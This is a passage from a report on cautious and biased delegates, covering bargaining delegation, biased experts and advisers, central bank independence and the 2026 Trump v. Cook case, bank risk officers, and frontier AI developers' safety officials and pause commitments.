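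When the proposer sees only whether there is a delegate, two outcomes are possible. In one, the responder hires nobody and gets $1. In the other, the responder hires a tough delegate, and the proposer, at least 80 percent sure that the delegate is tough, offers the high share. Koçkesen and Ok think that the second is more reasonable. A delegate costs money, and a responder would gain nothing by paying for one who accepted the low share, so the presence of a delegate suggests a tough mandate. This reasoning doesn't restore the advantage of hiring an aggressive manager, because the quantity example has only one equilibrium without delegates and secrecy doesn't change it.

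It also assumes that nobody can change the contract later. Once a low offer has been made, the responder loses $1 by refusing it, so the responder would like to pay the delegate the same fee for accepting. Schelling had noticed the same weakness in one of his examples, where a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can then try to find the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer, so the bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or doesn't want to settle.

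In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also found that delegation can help even when nobody observes it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate instructions or incentives, whether the parties meet repeatedly, and how likely the mandate is to become known. A principal in a long relationship may not need to publish the mandate if the delegate's conduct gradually reveals it.

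In the laboratory, people don't draw the inference that Koçkesen and Ok consider natural. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found in an experiment with a similar game that responders who used a delegate without showing the mandate got a smaller share, because proposers thought delegates were more willing to accept tough offers. Proposers who used delegates got a larger share, although the delegate didn't commit them to anything. So delegation can change what opponents do for reasons that have little to do with commitment. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed that a delegate had made it, which responders could not check.

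Making the commitment visible helps. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) gave responders a credible way to commit, before the bargaining started, to refusing offers. Responders used it, but less than the theory predicts.

A delegate's known character is more convincing to the other side than a contract. An owner can quickly cancel a bonus without outsiders noticing, but a negotiator who has publicly opposed a treaty for twenty years can't quietly change character. The principal can still send new instructions in private or settle over the negotiator's head, so the other side also has to believe that doing so would hurt the principal. Segendorff's example is a president whose decisions the public could reverse only through mass demonstrations and a political crisis. Rivals will believe in such a delegate, but the country can't easily reverse the delegate's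 choices if the talks fail.

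## Delegates whose bias makes them investigate more

A strict central banker or a tough negotiator is useful because of how other people react. A biased delegate can also help when nobody else reacts, because bias can change how much the delegate finds out before deciding. This benefit arises only if the delegate has to work to get information.

If the delegate already knows the facts, less bias is always better. Ball and Gao (2023) start from this case in *Benefiting from Bias*. Suppose the right decision is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between the actual decision and the right one. The delegate knows the right decision but wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. The principal's best policy is to let the delegate choose freely up to a cap, which should be lower when the bias is larger. The principal then loses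 about a tenth of the value of the delegate's knowledge if the bias is 0.1, half if it is 0.25, and all of it if it is 0.5.

### An expert who starts out less sure

In the model of Ilinov and colleagues, the expert at first knows no more than the principal but can investigate. The expert bears the burden of investigating, and the principal doesn't take it into account. Suppose a president has to appoint a minister to run a green transition and is 70 percent sure that a gradual policy is right. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them and the wrong one 0.

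If learning is all or nothing, the best minister is completely undecided. Suppose the effort of finding out the truth reduces the minister's payoff by 0.4. A minister who is already 70 percent sure that the gradual policy is right gains only 0.3 by finding out, so this minister adopts it without investigating. An undecided minister gains 0.5 and investigates.

Real investigators also choose what to look for, which gives the president a reason to want some agreement. In the full model, the cost of an investigation is proportional to how much the expert expects it to reduce their uncertainty. At one cost level, every expert who investigates ends up 80 percent sure one way or the other. An expert who starts at 70 percent needs only a little support to reach 80 but strong contrary evidence to fall to 20, so most of this expert's investigations confirm their initial view. The table shows the results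 at that cost level.

| Minister's initial confidence in the gradual policy | Correct when the gradual policy is right | Correct when the fast policy is right | Correct overall, as the president expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% (like-minded) | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 60% (best) | 89% | 66% | 82% |
| 50% (undecided) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 44% | 95% | 60% |

In general, if the president's confidence is p, the best minister's confidence is √p / (√p + √(1 − p)). This minister leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. The formula doesn't depend on how costly information is.

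The gain is small, about two percentage points in this example, and too much bias is worse than none. A minister who starts at 30 percent does investigate, but the president would do better by adopting the gradual policy without any investigation. A minister who starts at 80 percent or more learns nothing, because no finding worth the effort of obtaining it would change this minister's mind.

The best delegate is more doubtful than the principal about the policy the principal leans towards, but need not be more cautious. A president who leans towards the gradual policy should appoint someone more worried about the climate, and one who leans towards the fast policy should appoint someone less worried. The argument therefore supports a cautious delegate only if the principal is inclined to go ahead.

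Ilinov and colleagues also found that other tools add little once the principal has chosen the best expert. A bonus for being right doesn't help if it costs the principal as much as it is worth to the expert. Forbidding the option that looks best at the start doesn't help either, although it would force the expert to investigate the others. These results assume that a decision is simply right or wrong. When a nearly right decision is better than one that is far off, limiting the delegate's options can help.

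### Making ignorance uncomfortable

Ball and Gao study this second situation. Their delegate chooses how much effort to put in, which determines the chance of learning the right number exactly. If the effort fails, the delegate learns nothing. The principal can't see the effort or its result, but can forbid some decisions in advance.

A delegate who has learned nothing would choose something near the middle, since that is never far wrong. Forbidding the middle gives the delegate a worse result if they stay uninformed, and so encourages effort. Suppose the principal forbids everything between 0.45 and 0.55. An unbiased delegate who has learned nothing must then choose 0.45 or 0.55, both 0.05 away from the principal's best guess of 0.5.

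Now suppose the delegate has a bias of 0.04, and the principal moves all the limits up by 0.04, so that the forbidden range is 0.49 to 0.59. An ignorant delegate would like 0.54, which is again 0.05 from the nearest permitted decision, so the incentive to work is the same. This delegate is indifferent between 0.49 and 0.59, and the model assumes that an indifferent delegate takes the decision the principal prefers. That is 0.49, which is only 0.01 from the principal's best guess. The principal's average loss falls by 0.0024 when the delegate has learned nothing and rises by 0.0016 when the delegate knows the answer and aims 0.04 too high. If the delegate learns the answer half the time, the principal gains 0.0004 on average.

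In Ball and Gao's main example, the principal's preferred bias depends on the cost of information but never exceeds about 0.045. By comparison, delegating to an informed expert is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5. The largest gain from choosing the best bias is less than 1 percent of what a fully informed, unbiased delegate would be worth, and for some costs of information the principal gains nothing from bias. Because the example is symmetric, a bias towards lower decisions would work equally well.

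The principal also has to keep the ban in place. When the delegate has learned nothing, both would prefer 0.505 to 0.49, so the principal will be tempted to make an exception. A delegate who expects an exception has less reason to investigate. The same time inconsistency led governments to look for strict central bankers.

### Advisers who have to persuade somebody

Often the principal makes the decision and asks only for advice. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker but a different opinion about the facts. The adviser can't falsify evidence but can withhold it.

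Suppose the decision maker's best guess is 50 and the adviser's is 60. The adviser expects good evidence to bring the decision maker closer to 60, so finding some is worth the effort. An adviser whose best guess was also 50 would not have this motive. The adviser who thinks 60 also has a second reason to find something to report, because the decision maker will suspect an adviser who stays silent of hiding evidence for a low number.

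The drawback is that the adviser sometimes hides evidence. When the difference of opinion is small, the adviser's extra effort is worth more than the evidence lost, so the decision maker should choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little. This requires the decision maker to keep the final say, since an adviser with the power to decide has no need to persuade anyone. Ilinov and colleagues doubt that the result would hold if advisers could choose what to look for. They think such an adviser would probably collect different information, chosen to persuade, but no more of it.

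Dur and Swank (2005) found in *Producing and Manipulating Information* that the best adviser depends on whether the policymaker can check the evidence. If the policymaker sees only a recommendation, an adviser with no leaning for or against the project works hardest, because evidence is most likely to change their mind. A policymaker who leans towards the project should appoint someone who leans the same way but less strongly, similar to the green transition example.

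The answer changes if the existence of evidence depends on the adviser's effort and the policymaker can verify what the adviser finds. Suppose a policymaker expects a project to be worth 2 and will go ahead unless there is evidence against it. An investigation is equally likely to show that the project is 10 better or 10 worse than expected. Only bad news would change the decision, so the adviser's expected gain from investigating is half the loss that bad news would prevent. An adviser who also expects the project to be worth 2 would prevent a loss of 8, for an expected gain of 4. An adviser who expects it to be worth −6 would prevent a loss of 16, for an expected gain of 8. An adviser who expects it to be worth 8 would prevent a loss of 2, for an expected gain of only 1.

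Dur and Swank therefore recommend an adviser whose views are opposed to the policymaker's. In this example, even an adviser who would reject the project whatever the evidence investigates more than a like-minded one. Such an adviser needs evidence to convince the policymaker, but would have no reason to investigate if they made the decision themselves.

### Officials who like or dislike the people they deal with

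Few police officers or social workers are paid by results, so how hard they work depends partly on what they care about. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, asks whether such officials should favor the people they deal with, whom he calls clients. His answer depends on whether clients would benefit from accurate decisions.

If an operation benefits a patient who needs it by 10 and harms one who doesn't by 4, both patients want a careful diagnosis. A surgeon who cares about patients will diagnose more carefully, so the hospital should want one who cares a great deal.

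A tax inspector is in the opposite position. Suppose that avoiding an audit is worth 2 to an honest taxpayer and 10 to a cheat. If the inspector correctly works out whom to audit, the honest taxpayer gains 2 and the cheat loses 10. Taxpayers as a group would rather have a careless inspector, so an inspector who sympathizes with them has less reason to work carefully, and one who is hostile to them has more.

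Complaints can also make a hostile officer the better choice. Suppose a traffic fine costs any driver 5, guilty or innocent. On average, drivers then gain nothing from an accurate officer. But innocent drivers complain about wrongful fines, while guilty drivers who escape a fine do not. If complaints reverse half of the wrongful fines, accuracy saves an innocent driver only 2.5 on average and still costs a guilty one 5. Drivers then prefer a careless officer, so the police department should hire a hostile one.

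Welfare benefits and visas are harder to classify. All applicants want them, but those who qualify want them more. Officials should be more sympathetic when this difference is large, when applicants can't easily tell that an official has made a mistake, and when mistakes are expensive to investigate. Prendergast thinks this is a reason to want sympathetic doctors, but less of a reason to want sympathetic immigration officers.

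In this model, the best official is always either the most sympathetic or the most hostile one available. This is because the model assumes that the employer sees whatever the official finds, so bias affects only the official's effort. A hostile police officer who can invent or suppress evidence is a much worse choice than the model implies.

Some evidence suggests that real officials fit this pattern. Prendergast cites a 1964 survey in which 83 percent of social workers considered service to clients important and only 9 percent mentioned obligations to taxpayers. Studies of the police describe officers as suspicious and isolated from the public, but most of these studies rely on observation rather than statistics. Either attitude could also result from doing the job.

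### Agencies that believe in their mission

A regulator has to find problems as well as decide what to do about them. Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, argue that this is why presidents appoint agency heads with stronger views than their own. Someone who cares more than the president about clean air will look harder for dangerous pollutants, but will then regulate them more strictly than the president would like.

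In their model, a rule of strictness s has benefits proportional to s, say 10s, and costs of s²/2. The president would choose s = 10, for benefits of 100 and costs of 50. An agency that gives benefits 1.5 times the president's weight would choose 15, and one that gives them double weight would choose 20. Suppose the agency's chance of finding a pollutant is proportional to how much it values the resulting rule, and is 20 percent for a like-minded agency.

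| Agency's weight on benefits | Who sets the strictness | Chance of finding the pollutant | Value of the rule to the president | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (like-minded) | Agency | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| 1.5 | Agency | 45% | 37.5 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Agency | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Like-minded reviewer | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | Reviewer with a weight of 1.22 | 68% | 47.6 | 32.3 |

If the agency both finds the pollutant and writes the rule, the best weight in this example is 1.5. An agency with a weight of 2 finds the most pollutants, but its rules cost as much as they are worth to the president. The last two rows add a reviewer who sets the strictness once the agency has found the pollutant, so the president can appoint a very committed agency without getting the rules it would write. The best reviewer is a little stricter than the president, because the agency works harder when it expects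 a rule closer to the one it wants.

Here the bias is towards the agency's mission. If the mission is to prevent a harm, the best agency head is a cautious delegate in this report's sense. The same argument could apply to the people who test AI systems for dangers at the companies that build them. But the argument for caution applies only to finding new problems. If a president mainly wants to find old rules to relax, Bubb and Warren conclude that the best staff may be more hostile to regulation than the president.

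Review works less well if the agency can hide what it knows. Suppose a like-minded reviewer would set a strictness of 5 for a mild pollutant, 15 for a severe one, and about 10 if nobody knows which it is. An agency with a weight of 2 wants 10 for a mild pollutant, so it hides a finding that the pollutant is mild. An agency with a weight of 1.2 wants 6, which is closer to 5 than to 10, so it reports the finding. The president therefore has to limit the agency's bias even when there is a reviewer.

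Bubb and Warren illustrate the theory with American cases. Barack Obama appointed an environmentalist, Lisa Jackson, to run the Environmental Protection Agency, and Cass Sunstein, a supporter of cost-benefit analysis, to run the White House office that reviews regulations. In 2011 Sunstein's office stopped the agency's proposal for a stricter ozone standard. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is independent, so presidents cannot check it this way. Starting in 1969, Richard Nixon's appointees replaced many of its staff with committed consumer advocates, and enforcement increased sharply. In 1977 Jimmy Carter appointed an even more activist chairman. The commission then proposed restricting television advertising to children, which caused a backlash, and Congress limited its powers.

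These cases fit the model, but Bubb and Warren don't claim to have tested it against other explanations. Presidents also give such posts to reward the groups that supported them.

### Who applies for the job

All of this assumes the principal can find a delegate with the right bias. Ilinov and colleagues assume everybody knows each expert's opinion, perhaps from a public record, but they acknowledge that candidates may present their views strategically. For example, a candidate who knows the president wants a mild sceptic can pose as one.

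Prendergast considers the case where only the candidates know their preferences. If those preferences differ widely enough, the job attracts both the people the employer most wants and the people it least wants. A welfare office, for example, may attract applicants who want to help the poor and applicants who want to refuse them benefits, because both groups care about how the office decides cases. People with moderate views get less out of the job and look elsewhere. Higher pay encourages existing staff to work harder, but it also attracts applicants who care only about the money, so average effort can fall.

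## What the record of cautious appointees shows

Most of the evidence on cautious delegates comes from central banks, because many governments have delegated the same decision under different laws and inflation is easy to measure. A banker's dislike of inflation is hard to measure, so most researchers instead score the laws that protect the banker's independence. Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger treat independence and conservativeness as separate in *Central Bank Independence*, and Rogoff's argument requires both.

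### Laws and inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They gave each central bank an independence score from 1 to 4 by averaging two earlier indexes, which economists had built by reading the banks' statutes. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and averaged about 3 percent inflation. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6 percent, and Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5 percent. Inflation also varied more from year to year where politicians controlled the bank.

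The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review for members of Congress, lists weaknesses in studies of this kind. Researchers had to turn legal clauses into numbers, and some mixed periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. The mixing matters because a central bank that must hold its currency at a fixed rate against the dollar, as most did until the early 1970s, has little control over inflation, however independent it is.

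Laws also matter less where governments ignore them. When economists extended the comparison to 72 countries in 1992, legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. There, how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. A law might set a long term, but a new president could still push the governor out. Turnover is hard to interpret, though, because high inflation may itself lead to a governor's removal.

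Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, collected 59 studies of how independence affects inflation and tested whether differences in countries, periods and methods explained the differences in results. They found significant publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to print results of the expected kind. After allowing for it, they still found an effect of independence on inflation. In an earlier version of the paper, the result for rich countries depended on the index of independence and the period used, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

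Newer studies compare each country with itself before and after its laws change. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque study 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and find that reforms that increase central bank independence improve monetary discipline and credibility. Recent estimates for developing countries are also more encouraging than those of 1992. Greater independence is now estimated to lower inflation there by 1 to 6 percentage points on average.

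Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, find that the effect is much larger in the long run than in the short run. Inflation is persistent, so small yearly reductions build up. If four-fifths of last year's inflation carries over into this year's, a reform that lowers inflation by 1 point in its first year will eventually lower it by 5 points. A government that judges a new central bank after two years will therefore underestimate its effect.

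### The price that did not show up

In Rogoff's model, a cautious banker lowers inflation but makes output less steady. With the numbers from the earlier tables (χ = k = σ² = 1), output typically strays 0.50 from normal under a like-minded banker and 0.76 under the best cautious one, about 50% more. Alesina and Summers looked for this effect and found that political control of the central bank made no clear difference to the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Economists called this the free lunch, since independence seemed to lower inflation without harming growth or employment.

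The test may have been too weak, because the sixteen countries don't face the same shocks. A country with a like-minded banker and shocks 50% larger would have output as unsteady as a country with a strict banker and ordinary shocks. Differences of that size could easily hide a real increase in instability from appointing a strict banker.

In 1995, Alesina and Roberta Gatti developed a second explanation, that political control itself creates instability. If wage setters sign contracts before an election and the two parties would run different monetary policies, the policy will surprise them whoever wins, and output will move. An independent bank removes these surprises but responds less to ordinary shocks. In the example, output is steadier overall under the strict banker if political surprises alone would typically move it by more than about 0.6.

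The third explanation is that independence perhaps works by giving the decision to someone who isn't tempted to seek extra output, and who need not be strict. Suppose the wish for extra output, k, averages 1 but is stronger in some years, such as those before elections, and wage setters can see this coming. They build it into wages, so changes in k affect inflation but not output. An independent banker with society's weights and a k of zero would remove this effect on inflation.

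| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Typical swing in inflation | Typical swing in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, steady temptation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Government, temptation that varies by 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Rogoff's banker, w = 3.24, steady temptation | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Untempted banker with society's weights | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Alesina and Summers found that inflation was lower and steadier under independent banks, while output was much the same. The fourth row differs from the second in the same way, whereas output is less steady in the third row than in the first. The fourth banker also matches Blinder's description of the Federal Reserve. If this explanation is right, the classic evidence supports taking a decision away from people who are tempted, but is of little use in judging whether their replacement should be stricter than society.

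Some of the lost output does appear in studies of particular episodes rather than long averages. Debelle and Fischer found that bringing inflation down reduced output at least as much in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere. In the small model, such a loss means that wage setters doubted the policy, so a good statute alone does not seem to have convinced them.

To see what happens when governments instead weaken this protection, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 and identified the politically motivated ones. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons, and growth rose for a while after they arrived. The model's first equation implies such a rise in growth when inflation exceeds expectations.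 But governments may also raise spending when they install loyal governors, which could explain part of the growth.

### Did careful societies build careful banks?

In the early 1990s, the American economist Adam Posen offered the most serious rival explanation for the link between central bank independence and low inflation. He argued that in some societies a powerful group that dislikes inflation, above all the financial sector, secures both low inflation and an independent central bank. He measured the group's strength indirectly, from features such as whether banks could do every kind of financial business and whether the country was a federation. Once he accounted for that strength, independence no longer helped to predict inflation.

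Bernd Hayo made a similar case about the general public. Using European opinion surveys, he found that people in low-inflation countries were more sensitive to rising prices, and he suggested that a culture of price stability might lie behind both the law and the low inflation. The Congressional Research Service likewise said that the classic studies may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation.

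This account is mostly compatible with the theory of delegation, since Posen's financiers and Hayo's voters are the sort of audience that Lohmann thinks a central bank needs. The two differ about an inflation-averse country that keeps its central bank under political control. Posen would expect low inflation anyway, whereas Lohmann would expect the promise of low inflation to be easier to break without an institution behind it.

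Economists have tried to separate the two in several ways. The first is to add more information about each country to the comparison. Klomp and de Haan found that studies comparing only independence and inflation were biased by what they left out. But of the variables that other researchers had added, they found that only one kind, which combined independence with features of the labour market, made the effect of independence less significant.

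A second way to judge these reforms is to ask where a new law makes a difference. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, argued that a reform should do little where nothing restrains the government, because it will ignore the law, or where tight controls already keep policy reasonable. It should help most in between, and they found this pattern in inflation after central bank reforms. They also found signs that governments made up for losing control of monetary policy by spending more.

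The third way, comparing the same country before and after a reform, controls for anything about the country that doesn't change, such as a long-standing fear of inflation. It can't control for a change in public mood. Many countries made their central banks independent in the 1990s, when voters had just lived through high inflation and price rises were slowing almost everywhere. A country that has grown tired of inflation will both pass the law and vote for the policies that bring inflation down. The evidence suggests that the law helps, and helps most where someone will defend it, but because independence was not assigned at random, the size of its separate effect is uncertain.

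### Whether the person matters

It is hard to separate a central bank governor's effect from the institution's, because most countries change governors and laws together or not at all. Committees make this easier. On the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, up to twelve people vote at the same meeting, with the same staff forecasts and under the same law.

In *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2021), Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan studied every member of that committee since 1951. (Hawks are central bankers who lean towards higher interest rates, doves towards lower ones.) They used the inflation each member had lived through, giving recent years more weight, to calculate the inflation forecast that a person learning only from experience would make. This forecast helped to predict how members voted, how hawkish their speeches sounded and what inflation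 they projected. The average forecast of the members present also helped to explain the interest rate the committee chose, beyond what economic conditions would imply. Their best-known example is Henry Wallich, who grew up in Germany during the hyperinflation of the 1920s and dissented 27 times as a governor between 1974 and 1986.

So people differ in ways that affect policy. But these hawks are not quite like Rogoff's banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The study's evidence suggests that experience instead changed how much inflation they expected.

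Christopher Adolph's *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) examines the careers of central bankers in dozens of countries. Adolph found that those who came from private banks tended to deliver lower inflation than those who came from government ministries. He suggests that central bankers act partly with their next employer in mind. Governments know this, and parties of the left and right choose people from different backgrounds, so they can influence policy through appointments even where the law forbids interference. Adolph therefore argues that even legally independent central banks face a trade-off between inflation and economic performance.

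Evidence from changes of governor is consistent with this, though it concerns the opposite kind of appointee. Bolhuis and colleagues found stronger effects when the new governor held unorthodox views on monetary policy. People's long-term expectations of inflation rose only when a governor was both unorthodox and politically appointed. A loyal governor with conventional views did some damage, but the public seems to have treated it as temporary. The beliefs of wage setters and investors depend on who holds the job as well as on how that person was appointed. Studies of statutes can't test this part of Rogoff's argument.

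### Whether the protection holds

Legal protection doesn't stop politicians from pressuring central banks. Carola Binder tracked reports of political pressure on 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018 and found that roughly a tenth of them faced it in an average year, mostly to lower interest rates. Higher inflation tended to follow, perhaps because the banks gave way, or because politicians complain most in countries where inflation is already a problem.

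The United States has a longer record. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, used language models to search Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 for occasions when a serving politician publicly pressed the Federal Reserve about interest rates. Each call for lower rates reduced the rate that investors expected in the near future by about one basis point (0.01 percentage points), equivalent to raising the chance of a cut at the next meeting by four percentage points. The effect was gone beyond three months, and calls for higher rates had no effect.

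The effect is small, but it shouldn't exist if investors thought the Fed immune to political pressure. It was larger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration, which suggests that investors considered who sat on the board as well as the law. Leaving out Donald Trump's presidencies didn't weaken it. Expected inflation barely moved, so investors seem to have expected a slightly earlier rate cut and no lasting change in the Fed's aims. In Lohmann's model, a protected central banker behaves this way, making small concessions while the threat of an override goes unused.

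In August 2025 Trump acted on the threat, becoming the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to fire a governor. He announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors, over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies the accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her. The law allows removal only "for cause" but does not define cause, and the administration argued that no court could review the president's judgment of it.

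Cook sued, and the courts kept her in office while the case went on. On June 29, 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with her in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on procedural grounds, because the president had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer. They also said that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", and their reasoning was similar to Lohmann's. If any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, that knowledge would influence how governors voted, and a president could change policy without dismissing anybody.

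The ruling protects almost no agency other than the Fed. In a separate 6 to 3 decision the same day, the Court made it easier for the president to fire members of other independent agencies (Mueller, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as currently the only exception to a general rule that presidents may remove senior officials at will. The majority justified the exception by citing the early national banks, which the founding generation had deliberately kept out of presidential control.

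It is also a partial protection. The justices did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was sufficient cause, and a footnote left Trump free to try again with proper notice. In October the White House set up a three-member "committee of inquiry", consisting of his economic adviser and two other appointees, to recommend whether to fire her. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reports that both sides then asked the judge to pause the lawsuit until the hearing. Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer calls the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as December 14.

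More than fifteen months after the first attempt to remove her, Cook still votes on interest rates. This supports Rogoff's 1986 reply to the veil argument, in which he said that a central bank may need only enough procedure to slow the government down. How much protection the procedure gives next time depends on what the courts eventually accept as cause.

In a case that ended sooner, the Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over testimony about a building renovation. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that a judge threw out the subpoenas and that the department later dropped the matter.

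Investors showed little alarm at any of this. Fortune (2025) reported that on the night Trump announced the firing, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 2 basis points and share futures fell by 0.14 percent. *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?* records that by the close of the next day, thirty-year yields were up 3 basis points, the dollar had lost about a quarter of a percent and American shares had risen. If governments avoid interfering because they fear the bond market, this reaction gave them little to fear.

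Investors may have stayed calm because they don't care much, in which case the audience cost is lower than economists had assumed, or because they expected the courts to stop the president. Only a successful dismissal would show which explanation is right, since bond prices are consistent with both. However, one study that Baretti and colleagues cite finds that pressure during Trump's second term raised gold prices and volatility and lowered share prices, which had not been the pattern in his first.

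The president's other option is to wait for a vacancy. Trump wanted lower rates and chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell as chair. Within weeks Warsh was saying that the Fed would stay independent and bring inflation down, which probably ruled out the cuts, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026). These are early statements, not votes, but they fit a pattern in which holding the post makes appointees more cautious than the person who appointed them.

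### Risk officers in banks

Outside central banking, the closest equivalent to a cautious delegate is the chief risk officer of a commercial bank, who tracks how much the bank could lose and can object to loans and trades that others want to make. Shareholders and directors who value profit appoint this officer to focus on one kind of harm.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six facts. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. Ellul and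 Yerramilli measured risk mainly by the bank's share returns on the worst five percent of trading days.

Banks with a higher index had smaller losses on those days in the following year, and a higher return on assets. Banks that had a high index before the financial crisis of 2007 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Caution therefore didn't reduce these banks' profits, though ending the sample with a crisis makes caution look better. The same banks might have looked too cautious if the sample had ended in 2006.

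The index measures how hard it would be for a chief executive to ignore the officers, not how cautious they were. That is closer to the override cost than to Rogoff's w. Other studies had similar findings. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Benjamin Keys and colleagues found in 2009 that mortgages defaulted less often when they came from lenders that paid their risk managers a larger share of top salaries.

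Strong officers may not have caused the low risk. A careful board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, just as Posen's inflation-averse societies both build independent central banks and keep prices stable. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by using the previous year's index and comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any carefulness that never changes. But a board that had recently become more cautious could still produce the same pattern.

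Banks probably have lasting characters. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz showed in 2012 that banks whose shares did badly in the crisis of 1998 also did badly, and failed more often, in the crisis that began in 2007. Whatever made them fragile had lasted nine years and, presumably, through several changes of staff.

In a sociological study, *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complicated derivatives that later did so much harm. They offer two explanations. Many of the officers saw their task as getting the best return for a given risk, which made the derivatives look attractive. Traders may also have policed themselves less once someone else had the job. The first explanation points to a failure of selection, since the banks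 gave the title to people who weren't especially cautious. But traders would relax even under a cautious officer, and none of the models in the earlier sections allows for this.

Banks also overruled their risk officers with few immediate consequences. Lehman Brothers sidelined its risk chief, Madelyn Antoncic, and moved her to another post in 2007 while it was raising its own risk limits. It failed the next year. At the broker MF Global, Michael Roseman questioned the firm's large bets on European government bonds, and the firm replaced him early in 2011. It was bankrupt by November. Two failures prove little, because overruled officers whose firms did well rarely get written about. But neither firm faced a statute, a court or front-page coverage that would have made the decision harder at the time.

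Since the crisis, the Federal Reserve has required the largest American banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The rule should make the officer's effect easier to study, because it applies even to banks that would not have chosen to appoint one. But it arrived together with higher capital requirements and annual stress tests, and separating the officer's effect from theirs is about as hard as separating the effect of a central bank's statute from that of the voters who wanted it.

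## Cautious safety officials at frontier AI developers

Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now have an official whose job resembles that of a bank's chief risk officer. In September 2026 the foundation that controls OpenAI went further by giving a board seat to Paul Christiano, a researcher who thinks people could soon lose control of AI, and putting him on the committee that can halt the company's releases. Rogoff's argument supports such an appointment only if the developer faces a temptation it would like to resist and other people behave differently because of who will make the decision.

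### A promise to stop

Since 2023 developers have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Most set thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

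Such a promise is easy to make before the model exists. By the time the test results arrive, the developer has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be a few weeks behind. All twelve policies also allow for revision, so a developer that no longer likes its promise can rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals carried on.

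This looks like time inconsistency, but it could also be an honest change of mind. A developer that promised in 2023 to stop unilaterally may have expected governments or competitors to follow, then learned that they wouldn't. If it would not have made the promise knowing this, an official who held it to the promise would be enforcing a mistake. Outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart.

OpenAI has had a similar problem. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI was to specify those safeguards in an update before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before making the update. OpenAI therefore had to choose the safeguards when it already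 had the model and wanted to release it. It did pause some training and evaluation in August, and restarted its largest training run on August 28.

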